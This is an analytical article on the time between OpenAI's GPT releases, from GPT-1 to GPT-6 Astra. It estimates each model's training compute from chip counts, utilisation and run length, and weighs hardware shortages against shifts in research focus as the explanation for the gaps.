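# Gaps between GPT generations and between Nvidia chip generations: was the two-year lull after GPT-4 to be expected?

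## What counts as a generation and how a gap is measured

GPT is a series of AI language models from the American company OpenAI. The letters stand for "generative pre-trained transformer", and a transformer is a type of neural network. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues introduced the model that people now call GPT-1. They trained a network on a large body of unlabelled text, then adapted it to particular tasks. OpenAI has since reached GPT-6, and up to GPT-4 each new whole number meant a far larger training run.

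After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, OpenAI released no model trained with much more computation until GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Its rivals mostly stayed near GPT-4's scale too. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4.

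Some people took this lull as a sign that scaling had stopped working. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in an AI news publication, recalls headlines from late 2024 that declared scaling dead, based on reports that companies no longer got enough in return for ever larger training runs. GPT-4.5, which many users found disappointing, seemed to confirm this. Others thought companies were waiting for new chips and for data centres to put them in. Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI uses, releases a new generation roughly every two years, so a two-year pause might be normal.

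One way to judge the lull after GPT-4 is by a base rate, which is how often, or after how long, something happened in comparable past cases. A two-year wait is unremarkable if earlier GPT models arrived two or three years apart, but it needs explaining if they arrived every year. However, there are only six gaps to compare, and their lengths depend on what counts as a generation and when the measurement starts.

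### Training compute and how to estimate it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a model's final training run. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. GPT-4's training compute was about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 2 followed by 25 zeros. This measure excludes the experiments that come before the final run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than to develop GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller.

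Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. In post-training, the developer shapes how the pretrained model behaves and reasons. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which pushes a model towards answers that human raters prefer. According to Epoch AI, until about September 2024 most language models used around 100 times more compute in pretraining than in post-training. Pretraining compute is therefore a close approximation of total training compute for models up to GPT-4, but a less reliable one for later models.

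The work runs on accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic. (Most are GPUs, graphics processors by origin, and many sources simply call them that.) A cluster is a group of accelerators with a network fast enough for them to share one training run. Four quantities then determine the total:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI's methods guide, *Estimation*, gives 30 to 50% as typical for large runs.

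GPT-4 makes a good worked example, partly because its maker disclosed so little. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withholds the hardware and the training compute, citing competition and safety, so every figure for GPT-4 is an outside estimate. According to leaked data that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined and Transformer reports, OpenAI used around 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Suppose that 24,000 of them were working at any one time, with the rest spare or under repair. Each has a peak speed of about 0.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Then:

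- Peak speed of the cluster: 24,000 × 0.3 × 10¹⁵ = 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.
- Actual speed at 35% utilisation: about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.
- Length of the run: 2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 2.5 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 7.9 million seconds, or 92 days.

At 30% utilisation the training run would have taken 107 days, and at 50% it would have taken 64. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) also gives 90 to 100 days. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI calculated its compute estimate from the hardware and the duration. Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the numbers independently.

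The formula also shows why the argument about the lull is largely about chips. If OpenAI had wanted a run 100 times larger than GPT-4's, better utilisation could have supplied a factor of two or three at most, and running for a few extra months about as much. The rest had to come from more or faster chips. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that the H100, Nvidia's successor to the A100, is about three times as good, so a hundredfold increase would take some 800,000 H100s running for months. He estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs in total at the start of 2025, and it needed many of those to serve its users.

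By the same arithmetic, a tenfold increase needs about 80,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used between 40,000 and 100,000, so OpenAI's run was about as large as one would guess from its hardware. This modestly supports the view that OpenAI was waiting for chips, but it leaves open whether OpenAI would have built up faster if it had expected better returns.

### What a whole number means

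OpenAI's convention is that each whole-number increase in a GPT model's name represents about 100 times more training compute. An increase of half a number represents a factor of 10 (10 × 10 = 100), so the name GPT-4.5 implies about 10 times the compute of GPT-4. The earlier models followed this convention only loosely. GPT-3 used roughly 300 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 used about 70 times that of GPT-3.

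Epoch AI found that the compute of notable models grew by a factor of 4 to 5 a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that pace, a hundredfold increase takes 2.9 to 3.3 years, and a tenfold increase takes 17 to 20 months. A new generation every two years would require tenfold growth every year, which You considers unrealistic. The often-quoted figure of "2.5 to 3 years" per GPT generation is thus close to what the compute trend implies for a full hundredfold step, but it matches the models' actual release dates much less well.

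Model names are a poor measure of compute. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was likely an attempt at building "GPT-5". If so, OpenAI chose the number only after seeing the result.

Model size and training compute can also move in opposite directions between models with the same generation number. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) inferred from the price and speed of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, that it had around 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), compared with 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. Yet Epoch AI estimates GPT-4o's training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly double GPT-4's. A smaller model can use more compute if its developer trains it on far more text.

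One could instead define a generation by performance. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 and GPT-5 were both large leaps over the previous generation on benchmarks, the standard tests of model ability, so GPT-5 would count as a new generation by that definition. But compute is the relevant measure for a question about hardware, because chips supply compute.

### Three clocks

Even once we have chosen which models to compare, the length of a gap depends on how we date each model: by the end of its training, by its public release, or by the first time any developer's run reached a given amount of compute.

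The end of training is the closest of these dates to the hardware, because it marks when the cluster finished the job. OpenAI states that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release. Epoch AI thinks the GPT-4.5 run probably lasted from May to September 2024, which would make the gap 25 months. Companies seldom give such dates, and "finished training" is ambiguous when they do. OpenAI kept improving GPT-4 between August and its release, so the phrase cannot have meant that all post-training was over.

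Measured by release dates, which are public for every model, the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 is 23 months. But release dates also reflect delays that have nothing to do with chips. The nearly three years between GPT-3 and GPT-4, for example, include the seven months of testing and adjustment just before GPT-4's release. The choice of date also matters for GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019 but did not release in full until November. Counting from November would cut the gap to GPT-3 from 15 months to 6. The table below follows the usual practice of counting from announcement to announcement.

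The third option is to measure the time until the first run reaches a given compute, regardless of the model's name or developer. The gap then depends heavily on the threshold. Google's Gemini Ultra, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than doubled GPT-4's compute in December 2023, after nine months. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, which came 23 months after GPT-4 and used roughly 22 times as much compute. In late 2025, You told Transformer that he did not expect a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about 50 times GPT-4's compute, until 2027, which would be nearly four years after GPT-4.

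For comparing the whole series, release dates are the only practical choice, with a correction wherever the end of training is known.

### The dates and the estimates

All the compute figures here are estimates, and the months run from the previous row.

| Model | Release | Gap in months | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | – | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ | Order of magnitude only |
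| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 8 | about 10²¹ | Order of magnitude, from a comparison in Transformer |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 15 | 3 × 10²³ | Epoch AI |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 34 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI, from reported hardware and duration |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 23 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI, from benchmark scores; probably too low |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6 | No figure | Probably less than GPT-4.5 |
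| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 13 | No figure | OpenAI's largest run so far |

GPT-3's figure is the firmest, because Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) published the model's size and an account of its compute in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. GPT-4's is much less certain. Epoch AI grades its estimates by how far off they might be, and its guide gives GPT-4 as an example of the lowest grade, "Speculative", which allows for an error of about 30 times in either direction. A true figure 30 times higher seems implausible, since it would have required some 700,000 A100s for three months in 2022, and Josh You estimates that OpenAI had only around 500,000 GPUs in total at the start of 2025.

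The GPT-4.5 figure is the least reliable. Epoch AI had too little information to calculate it directly, so it estimated the figure from how much compute other models had needed to reach the same benchmark scores. In tests on models of known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It also underestimates compute for any model that performs poorly for its size, as critics said GPT-4.5 did.

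The chip formula gives a different answer of between 1 × 10²⁶ and 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 5 to 21 times GPT-4, using Epoch AI's ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and 90 to 165 days at 35% utilisation. This hardware estimate looks like the better guide. Its range includes the tenfold increase that the name implies, and its upper limit on the number of chips fits a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, that Astra was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs.

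Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that Astra was its largest training run ever, but gives no total in FLOP.

Of the three gaps before the lull, only the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 fits the "2.5 to 3 years" that people quote. The others were 8 and 15 months. If only whole-numbered versions count, the next gap, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, was 29 months. That is close to 2.5 years, but GPT-5 was far less than a hundredfold step.

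The gaps alone are also not enough to judge whether the lull was long. The 23 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 were slightly longer than the 19-month average of the first three gaps, but shorter than the 34 months before GPT-4. The growth rate of compute across each gap is a fairer measure. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, compute grew about 4.5-fold a year. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, it grew only 1.8-fold a year on the benchmark-based figure, about 3.3-fold if the total increase was exactly tenfold, and 5-fold at the top of the hardware range, which would mean that the growth of OpenAI's largest runs did not slow.

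## From GPT-1 to GPT-3: gaps of eight and fifteen months

OpenAI took 23 months to get from GPT-1 to GPT-3, and in that time the compute of its GPT training runs grew somewhere between 4,000-fold and 17,000-fold. That is 70- to 160-fold a year, compared with 4- to 5-fold for notable AI models in general. OpenAI started with a very small run and then chose to use far more of the hardware that already existed, so new chips contributed little to the growth.

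### The three training runs

The three models differ mainly in size. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues kept GPT-2's design almost unchanged but made the model more than a hundred times larger.

| | GPT-1 | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 117 million | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Training text | About 5 GB of books | 40 GB of web pages | 570 GB of filtered web pages, plus books, Wikipedia and other text |
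| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ to 8.3 × 10¹⁹ | About 1.9 × 10²¹ | 3.14 × 10²³ |
| Chips | 8 GPUs | Probably 32 Google TPUs | Nvidia V100s, at most 10,000 |
| Duration | One month | Probably one week | Not disclosed |

Radford and colleagues trained GPT-1 for 100 passes over a collection of more than 7,000 unpublished books. According to OpenAI's announcement, the training ran on a single machine with eight GPUs. OpenAI estimated the compute there as 8 GPUs × 30 days × 12 trillion FLOP per second × 33% utilisation, or 0.96 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a whole day, so this comes to about 8.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The figure in Epoch AI's table of training runs is less than a quarter as large.

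The jump to GPT-2 was therefore about 100-fold using Epoch AI's figure but only about 23-fold using OpenAI's. OpenAI knew its own hardware and how long the run took, so its figure probably deserves more weight, although the 33% looks like a rule of thumb.

Radford, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on text from millions of web pages (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019). The best available account of the hardware is secondhand, from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who was working elsewhere in 2019. In a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), he wrote that OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for seven days, at a cost of about $43,000. Brown and colleagues put GPT-2's compute at "tens of petaflop/s-days", which fits Epoch AI's estimate of 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 22 petaflop/s-days.

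GPT-3's compute follows from its size. In training, each parameter takes part in about six operations for every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model reads. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, produce the prediction, and the other four work out how to correct the parameters afterwards. The run covered 300 billion tokens:

6 × 174.6 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP

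This is about 165 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-2. The often-quoted factor of 300 is based on a lower estimate for GPT-2, about 10²¹ FLOP. With either estimate, the increase was at least as large as the 100-fold step that OpenAI's convention assigns to each whole version number, and it took 15 months.

### Old chips in a new cluster

Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on V100s, which Nvidia had been selling since 2017, using "part of a high-bandwidth cluster provided by Microsoft". They do not identify the cluster, but it was almost certainly the one that Microsoft announced on 19 May 2020, nine days before the GPT-3 paper came out. The Next Web's *Microsoft just built 'one of the top five most powerful' supercomputers* (2020) reports that it had 10,000 GPUs and more than 285,000 CPU cores. According to ITPro's *Microsoft, in collaboration with OpenAI, unveils AI supercomputer* (2020),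 Microsoft developed it exclusively for OpenAI's models, under a 2019 partnership that included a $1 billion investment. OpenAI must have been using it well before the announcement, since the GPT-3 paper reports dozens of tests on the finished model.

OpenAI did not have to wait for a new accelerator between GPT-2 and GPT-3. The V100 had been on the market for over a year when GPT-2 appeared. If Karpathy's account is right, GPT-3 was trained on an older chip design than GPT-2, because Google introduced the TPU v3 in 2018, after the V100. Nvidia announced the V100's successor, the A100, in the same month as GPT-3, too late to be used in its training.

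It is unclear how many of the 10,000 chips OpenAI used for GPT-3. Epoch AI lists all of them, while the paper mentions only "part of" a cluster. A V100 has a peak speed of about 0.125 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 20 to 30% utilisation, all 10,000 would have finished the run in 10 to 15 days, and a quarter of them in about 40 to 60 days. Both are shorter than the 90 to 100 days reported for GPT-4, so OpenAI could probably have done a larger training run even on this cluster. The full cluster could have repeated GPT-2's training run in about two hours.

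The cost was also modest next to the money available. At GPT-2's price per operation, GPT-3's final run would have cost about $7 million, less than 1% of Microsoft's investment. This rough figure leaves out all the earlier experiments. Even so, when Brown and colleagues found that a bug had left some test material in the training data, they decided against a second run because of the cost.

Training GPT-3 took engineering work as well as money and chips. Its parameters take up about 350 GB at two bytes each, and a V100 has at most 32 GB of memory, so OpenAI had to split the model across many chips and keep them all busy. Six of the GPT-3 paper's authors worked on making the clusters run the largest models efficiently. A participant in the discussions summarised in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) compared projects of this size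 to particle accelerator experiments, which also depend on many people with different skills. But OpenAI could do this work with existing hardware, and it evidently took no more than 15 months.

### Where the unused capacity came from

GPT-1 was tiny even by the standards of 2018. OpenAI trained it on eight GPUs, each with a peak speed of 12 trillion FLOP per second, although the V100, about ten times as fast on paper, was already on sale. The Microsoft cluster used for GPT-3 had 1,250 times as many chips, each about ten times as fast, so the available peak speed rose by a factor of about 13,000. The number of chips contributed far more to this increase than their speed.

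Other AI projects had been running at a much larger scale for years. Epoch AI estimates that Google's translation system GNMT used 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in 2016, over three times as much as GPT-2 would use more than two years later. A May 2018 version of the image-recognition model ResNeXt used 8.7 × 10²¹ FLOP on 336 chips. OpenAI itself had used 6.7 × 10²² FLOP on 1,536 chips to train OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2.

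GPT-3 was a much smaller jump when compared with these runs. It used 165 times as much compute as GPT-2, but less than five times as much as OpenAI Five and about three times as much as Meena, a Google chatbot from January 2020. From GNMT to GPT-3, the compute used by the largest run in Epoch AI's table grew 47-fold in 44 months, or a little under 3-fold a year. The GPT series grew much faster because GPT-1 used far less compute than the largest runs of its time.

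Language models were behind partly because researchers had been using their compute for other things. *AI and Compute*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes how the largest models classified images early in the deep learning era and played games around the mid-2010s. Researchers turned to language only after the invention of the transformer. Language models could then grow quickly to a scale that was already normal elsewhere in AI. Epoch AI finds that the largest language models caught up with the largest AI models of any kind around mid-2020, and that their growth then slowed to about 5-fold a year.

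Epoch AI offers a more general explanation, which it calls a "compute overhang". Until about 2018, AI experiments were small compared with the computing power available, so developers could scale up quickly once they saw that scaling worked. Beyond roughly 10²² FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, and scaling slowed. Epoch AI is not confident in this account, and its estimate of when the slowdown began ranges from late 2016 to 2019.

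The GPT runs fit it reasonably well. GPT-2 was below the 10²² threshold and needed only a week on rented chips. GPT-3 was about 30 times above it, and OpenAI needed a dedicated cluster, which took a large investment from Microsoft. "Unused capacity" therefore means something slightly different for GPT-3, because the chips were already on the market but someone had to buy 10,000 of them and connect them. That takes more work than switching on idle machines, but it is quicker than waiting for Nvidia to design a new chip.

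### What the scaling laws contributed

A much larger run was possible, but OpenAI also needed a reason to think it was worth paying for. In its GPT-1 announcement, OpenAI had already predicted "significant room for improvement" from more compute and data, but it did not estimate how much.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, provided one in January 2020. They trained a large number of language models at OpenAI, with sizes from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion, and measured each model's loss, which is a score for how badly it predicts the next token. When they divided the compute sensibly between model size and data, the loss fell along a smooth curve:

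loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

With this exponent, 100 times more compute lowers the loss by about 21%, and another factor of 100 lowers it by 21% again. The returns diminish predictably, and the researchers saw no sign of the curve flattening at the largest scales they tried.

They also worked out how best to use more compute. For every tenfold increase, the model should become about five times larger, while the amount of data should only double. The number of training steps, which have to happen one after another, should rise by only about 15% for a hundredfold increase in compute. This made larger clusters unusually useful, because a developer could add chips to do most of the extra work in parallel, without making the run much longer.

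GPT-3's design followed this advice closely, or even went beyond it. The model had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2 but, if Epoch AI's compute estimate for GPT-2 is right, was trained on only about 1.4 times as many tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits the recommendation with leading to models as large as GPT-3.

The paper was published in January 2020, so it cannot have prompted the 2019 deal with Microsoft. But all ten of its authors also worked on GPT-3, and Brown and colleagues credit Kaplan and McCandlish with first predicting that a giant language model would keep improving. Most likely, the results circulated inside OpenAI before publication and persuaded the company to put so much of its new capacity into one model.

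GPT-3 was still a gamble. Kaplan and colleagues expected their trends to break down at or before about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, and warned that this figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. GPT-3 used 3,640, below the central estimate but well above the low end. One sceptical group of researchers had noted that doubling a model's size improved its score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, by only 1.5%. They concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward".

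GPT-3 raised the record on that test from 68% to 76% with no worked examples in the prompt and to 86% with some. Brown and colleagues found that the loss kept following the predicted curve for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations. People had therefore doubted scaling after a disappointing result before 2024. Those doubts proved wrong in 2020, but this is weak evidence about whether the later ones were right.

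### What the short gaps say about later ones

Both gaps depend on the date chosen for GPT-2. OpenAI's *Better Language Models and Their Implications* announced the model in February 2019, but the company withheld the trained version because it feared malicious uses, then released larger versions in stages until November. Using the November date lengthens the gap before GPT-2 from 8 months to 17 and shortens the gap before GPT-3 by the same amount.

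February is the better date for a comparison with hardware, because OpenAI had finished training the model by then and the delay had nothing to do with chips. As for the fears, Brown and colleagues reported in 2020 that they had monitored forums where people discuss misinformation and fraud and found few experiments with language models and no successful deployments.

Whichever date is used, OpenAI made both jumps while the V100 was Nvidia's leading data-centre chip. A hundredfold step therefore doesn't require a new generation of chips if the previous model used only a small part of existing chips' capacity.

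That condition no longer held after GPT-3. Another hundredfold increase would have kept all 10,000 Microsoft V100s busy for roughly three to four years at the same 20 to 30% utilisation. OpenAI could no longer catch up with larger projects elsewhere, because it now had the largest one. The gaps of 8 and 15 months are therefore a poor base rate for the time between GPT-3 and GPT-4 or the lull that followed.

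## From GPT-3 to GPT-4: a gap of nearly three years

GPT-4's training run took only about three of the nearly 34 months between the releases of GPT-3 and GPT-4. It began roughly two years after GPT-3 came out, and OpenAI spent another seven months on the model before releasing it. The simplest explanation for the wait before training is that OpenAI needed a much bigger machine, but some people think it had turned to a different kind of research.

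### Where the 34 months went

OpenAI has given only enough dates for a rough timeline. In its March 2023 announcement of GPT-4, it wrote that it had spent the previous two years rebuilding its training software and designing a supercomputer with Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and that it had trained GPT-3.5 a year earlier as a first test of the system. The project therefore began around March 2021, and the test took place around March 2022. GPT-4's own training run ended in August 2022 and reportedly lasted 90 to 100 days, which puts its start around May 2022.

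| Period | Months | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 to March 2021 | 10 | No publicly known work on GPT-4's machine |
| March 2021 to March 2022 | 12 | OpenAI and Microsoft designed and built the new cluster |
| March to May 2022 | 2 | OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 as a test and fixed bugs |
| May to August 2022 | 3 | GPT-4's training run |
| August 2022 to March 2023 | 7 | Testing and adjustment |

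The boundaries between the first four periods could each be wrong by a few months.

Nvidia had announced the A100 by the time GPT-3 came out, so OpenAI was waiting for a large cluster of A100s rather than for the chip itself. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues compiled data on about 500 machines and found that the older V100 made up more than 90% of installed performance between 2019 and 2021. The A100 became the most common chip only by 2023.

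Microsoft's public statements are consistent with this. *Microsoft supercomputers*, a compilation of those statements, records that the company's Voyager system entered the TOP500 supercomputer ranking at number 10 in November 2021, based on a speed test of 264 servers. At eight A100s per server, that is 2,112 chips, less than a tenth of what GPT-4 reportedly needed. Microsoft may have owned larger clusters that it did not enter. But Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, later said that in 2022 the company delivered the machine that trained GPT-4. So at least 19 months passed between the A100's announcement and the delivery of a cluster big enough for GPT-4.

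In a 2023 Microsoft article, *How Microsoft's bet on Azure unlocked an AI revolution*, Nidhi Chappell, who ran the product side of Azure's supercomputing, said the clusters were larger than anything the makers of the chips and network equipment had tested, and nobody knew whether the hardware would work at that scale. Microsoft and its partners added capacity in steps, testing the limits of the cooling and backup power as they went. The article promotes Microsoft's own work, but building in steps would help to explain why the cluster took so long.

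OpenAI also had software to write. For a run as large as GPT-4's, it was not feasible to try out many settings at full scale, so the company wanted to know in advance how the run would go. It trained small models in the same way as GPT-4, measured their loss and fitted a curve:

loss = a × compute^b + c

Here b is negative, so loss falls as compute grows, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI says it accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much compute, and that it did so shortly after the run began, without using any partial results.

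The last seven months had little to do with hardware. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe the model in August 2022, and it was still testing the launch version internally on 10 March 2023, days before the release. It also asked forecasters how the launch might affect racing between AI developers, and reported their prediction that waiting six more months would reduce the pressure to race. If OpenAI had waited that long, the gap would have been 40 months with the same chips.

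The gap was shorter when measured from the end of one training run to the end of the next. OpenAI has not said when it finished training GPT-3, but *On the workflow, opportunities and challenges of developing foundation model in geophysics* (2025) reproduces a table in which Thompson (2024) estimates a date of April 2020. That would make the gap 28 months. On that estimate, compute grew about sixfold a year between the two runs, compared with 4.5-fold when measured by release dates.

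### The training run

Estimates of the size of GPT-4's cluster range from 20,000 to 25,000 A100s. The leaked SemiAnalysis figures reported by Longport (2023) also include a utilisation range that starts at 32%.

The reported layout helps explain the low utilisation. OpenAI reportedly split the arithmetic within each layer of the network among eight chips and divided the layers into 15 successive stages. One copy of the model therefore occupied 8 × 15 = 120 chips, and the cluster had room for about 200 copies working on different text. Text has to pass through the stages in order, so some chips sit idle while they wait for the stage before them.

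*A.I. tools fueled a 34% spike in Microsoft's water consumption* (O'Brien and Fingerhut, 2023) reports that Microsoft built a data centre in Iowa solely for OpenAI to train GPT-4. In July 2022, the month before the training ended, Microsoft pumped about 11.5 million gallons of water into its data centres there, or 6% of the water used in the district. That is consistent with a large training run, but these data centres draw cooling water only on hot days, so their use would rise in July anyway.

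In October 2026, 19,200 A100s from a former Microsoft supercomputer appeared on eBay. *Microsoft supercomputers* suggests that they may have come from the Iowa machine, because the seller's warehouse is in neighbouring Minnesota. If so, that would roughly fit the lower estimate of the number of chips used for GPT-4. But the warehouse's location is weak evidence, and Microsoft has owned many other A100s.

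Estimates of the cost of training GPT-4 differ mainly in the price used for an hour of chip time. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives $40 million, counting the value that the hardware lost during the run, plus electricity. Thompson's table gives $224 million, which is what 57 million chip-hours would cost at a public cloud price of $3.93 each.

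The purchase price matters more to the question of delay because someone had to pay it before the run could start. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's hardware cost about $800 million to buy. That is four-fifths of Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI, whereas GPT-3's final run had cost less than 1% of that investment.

### Faster chips, more chips and a longer run

Thompson's estimates let us divide the increase in compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4 into its parts. The utilisation figures below are calculated from the other numbers.

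| | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed per chip (FLOP per second) | 0.13 × 10¹⁵ | 0.312 × 10¹⁵ | 2.4 times |
| Number of chips | 10,000 | 25,000 | 2.5 times |
| Length of run | 15 days | 95 days | 6.3 times |
| Utilisation | 19% | 33% | 1.8 times |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.14 × 10²³ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 67 times |

On these numbers the longer run contributed most, but this conclusion depends on how much of Microsoft's cluster OpenAI used for GPT-3, which nobody outside the companies knows. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) assumes about 1,000 V100s instead of 10,000. At the same utilisation, training GPT-3 on 1,000 V100s would have taken 150 days, longer than training GPT-4, and GPT-4 would have used 25 times as many chips.

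The number of chip-days is more reliable than the number of chips or days alone, because it doesn't depend on how the GPT-3 run was divided between the two. It rose about 16-fold, from 150,000 for GPT-3 to 2.4 million for GPT-4. The A100's higher speed increased compute by only a further factor of 2.4.

OpenAI could in principle have trained GPT-4 on V100s, but the new chip made the project much more practical. With 25,000 V100s, the run would have taken about seven and a half months at the same utilisation. Finishing in 95 days would have required about 60,000, six times as many as in the 2020 cluster and far beyond a scale that Microsoft's engineers already found daunting. Even with the new chip, OpenAI and Microsoft had to build a far larger machine and run it for longer.

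### Was OpenAI busy with something else?

The rival explanation is that OpenAI stopped trying to build bigger models for a while because it had found better uses for its time. In 2021 it released Codex, a version of GPT-3 for writing code. In early 2022 it released InstructGPT, which it had trained with human feedback to follow instructions, and the GPT-3.5 models and ChatGPT came later. People who favour this explanation often add that OpenAI had learned its models were too large for the amount of text it trained them on.

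That finding is best known from the Chinchilla paper, which DeepMind researchers published in March 2022. Erdil explains that the earlier scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues recommended far more parameters per token of training text. The DeepMind researchers found that developers should increase parameters and training tokens at the same rate. The usual rule of thumb from their work is about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3.

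The formula for training compute shows how different GPT-3 would have been under this rule. At six operations per parameter per token, a model with N parameters and 20 × N tokens needs:

6 × N × 20N = 120N²

Setting this equal to GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP gives about 51 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. GPT-3 was therefore more than three times too large and was trained on less than a third of the text it should have been.

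The Chinchilla paper appeared 22 months after GPT-3 and only about two months before GPT-4's training run began, so its publication can't explain most of the delay. OpenAI might have discovered the same thing privately, but there is no public evidence that it did early enough to matter.

The finding also gave OpenAI little reason to wait. By showing how to divide a given amount of compute between model size and data, it made large runs more attractive, because each operation would achieve more. It could have caused a delay if OpenAI had needed to collect much more text, since the same rule calls for about 8 trillion tokens for a run of GPT-4's size, 28 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. But most of GPT-4's pretraining data ends in September 2021, which suggests that OpenAI had gathered much of it about six months before the Chinchilla paper came out.

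The other products are not strong evidence either. OpenAI made Codex and InstructGPT by further training GPT-3 models, which takes far less compute than training a large model from scratch. This work may have occupied some of OpenAI's researchers, but it would not have tied up a cluster of 25,000 chips. GPT-3.5 arguably supports the other side, since OpenAI trained it to test the system it was preparing for GPT-4. The interest in getting more out of existing models could even have been a response to scarce compute, because a company with idle chips has less reason to save compute.

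Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned AI supercomputers had about ten times the speed that the largest training runs needed. This supports the rival explanation, because it suggests that some developer could have done a considerably bigger run in 2021 than anyone did. The comparison probably overstates the spare capacity, because it rates each machine by its fastest number format, which developers did not necessarily use for training. It also leaves out the compute that companies needed for experiments. A large cluster at another company also would not have helped OpenAI.

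Epoch AI also tests this by projecting forward from GPT-3. If training compute had grown fourfold a year, the largest model by March 2023 would have used about 10²⁵ FLOP, and if it had grown fivefold, 3 × 10²⁵. GPT-4 falls between the two, so there is no shortfall for a change of direction to explain. This is partly circular, because Epoch AI included GPT-4 in the data it used to calculate the trend. In data from before GPT-3, it finds growth rates of 3.2- to 6.9-fold a year, which would put the largest model of March 2023 between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 is well within that range too.

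Hardware seems to explain the gap better than a change of direction does. A change of direction could account for some of the ten months before work on the new machine began, when the A100 was new and OpenAI had no known plan for a large cluster of them. After that, OpenAI was preparing for a bigger run, whatever else it released.

### What other laboratories did meanwhile

Other companies set new records for training compute between GPT-3 and GPT-4. In October 2021, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model with 530 billion parameters. They trained it on about 270 billion tokens, which works out to roughly 9 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly three times GPT-3's compute. In April 2022, 22 months after GPT-3, Google followed with PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens, or 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times GPT-3's compute. Epoch AI finds that both models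 lie close to the line it projects from GPT-3.

No rival reached GPT-4's level before OpenAI did. If OpenAI's change of direction had been the main cause of the gap, a rival that kept scaling might have got there first. Google was much richer than OpenAI and had its own chips, yet its PaLM used only about an eighth of GPT-4's compute. This doesn't prove that hardware held everyone back, since Google may have been less willing to bet on one enormous model, but it suggests that a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP was hard for anyone to arrange before 2022.

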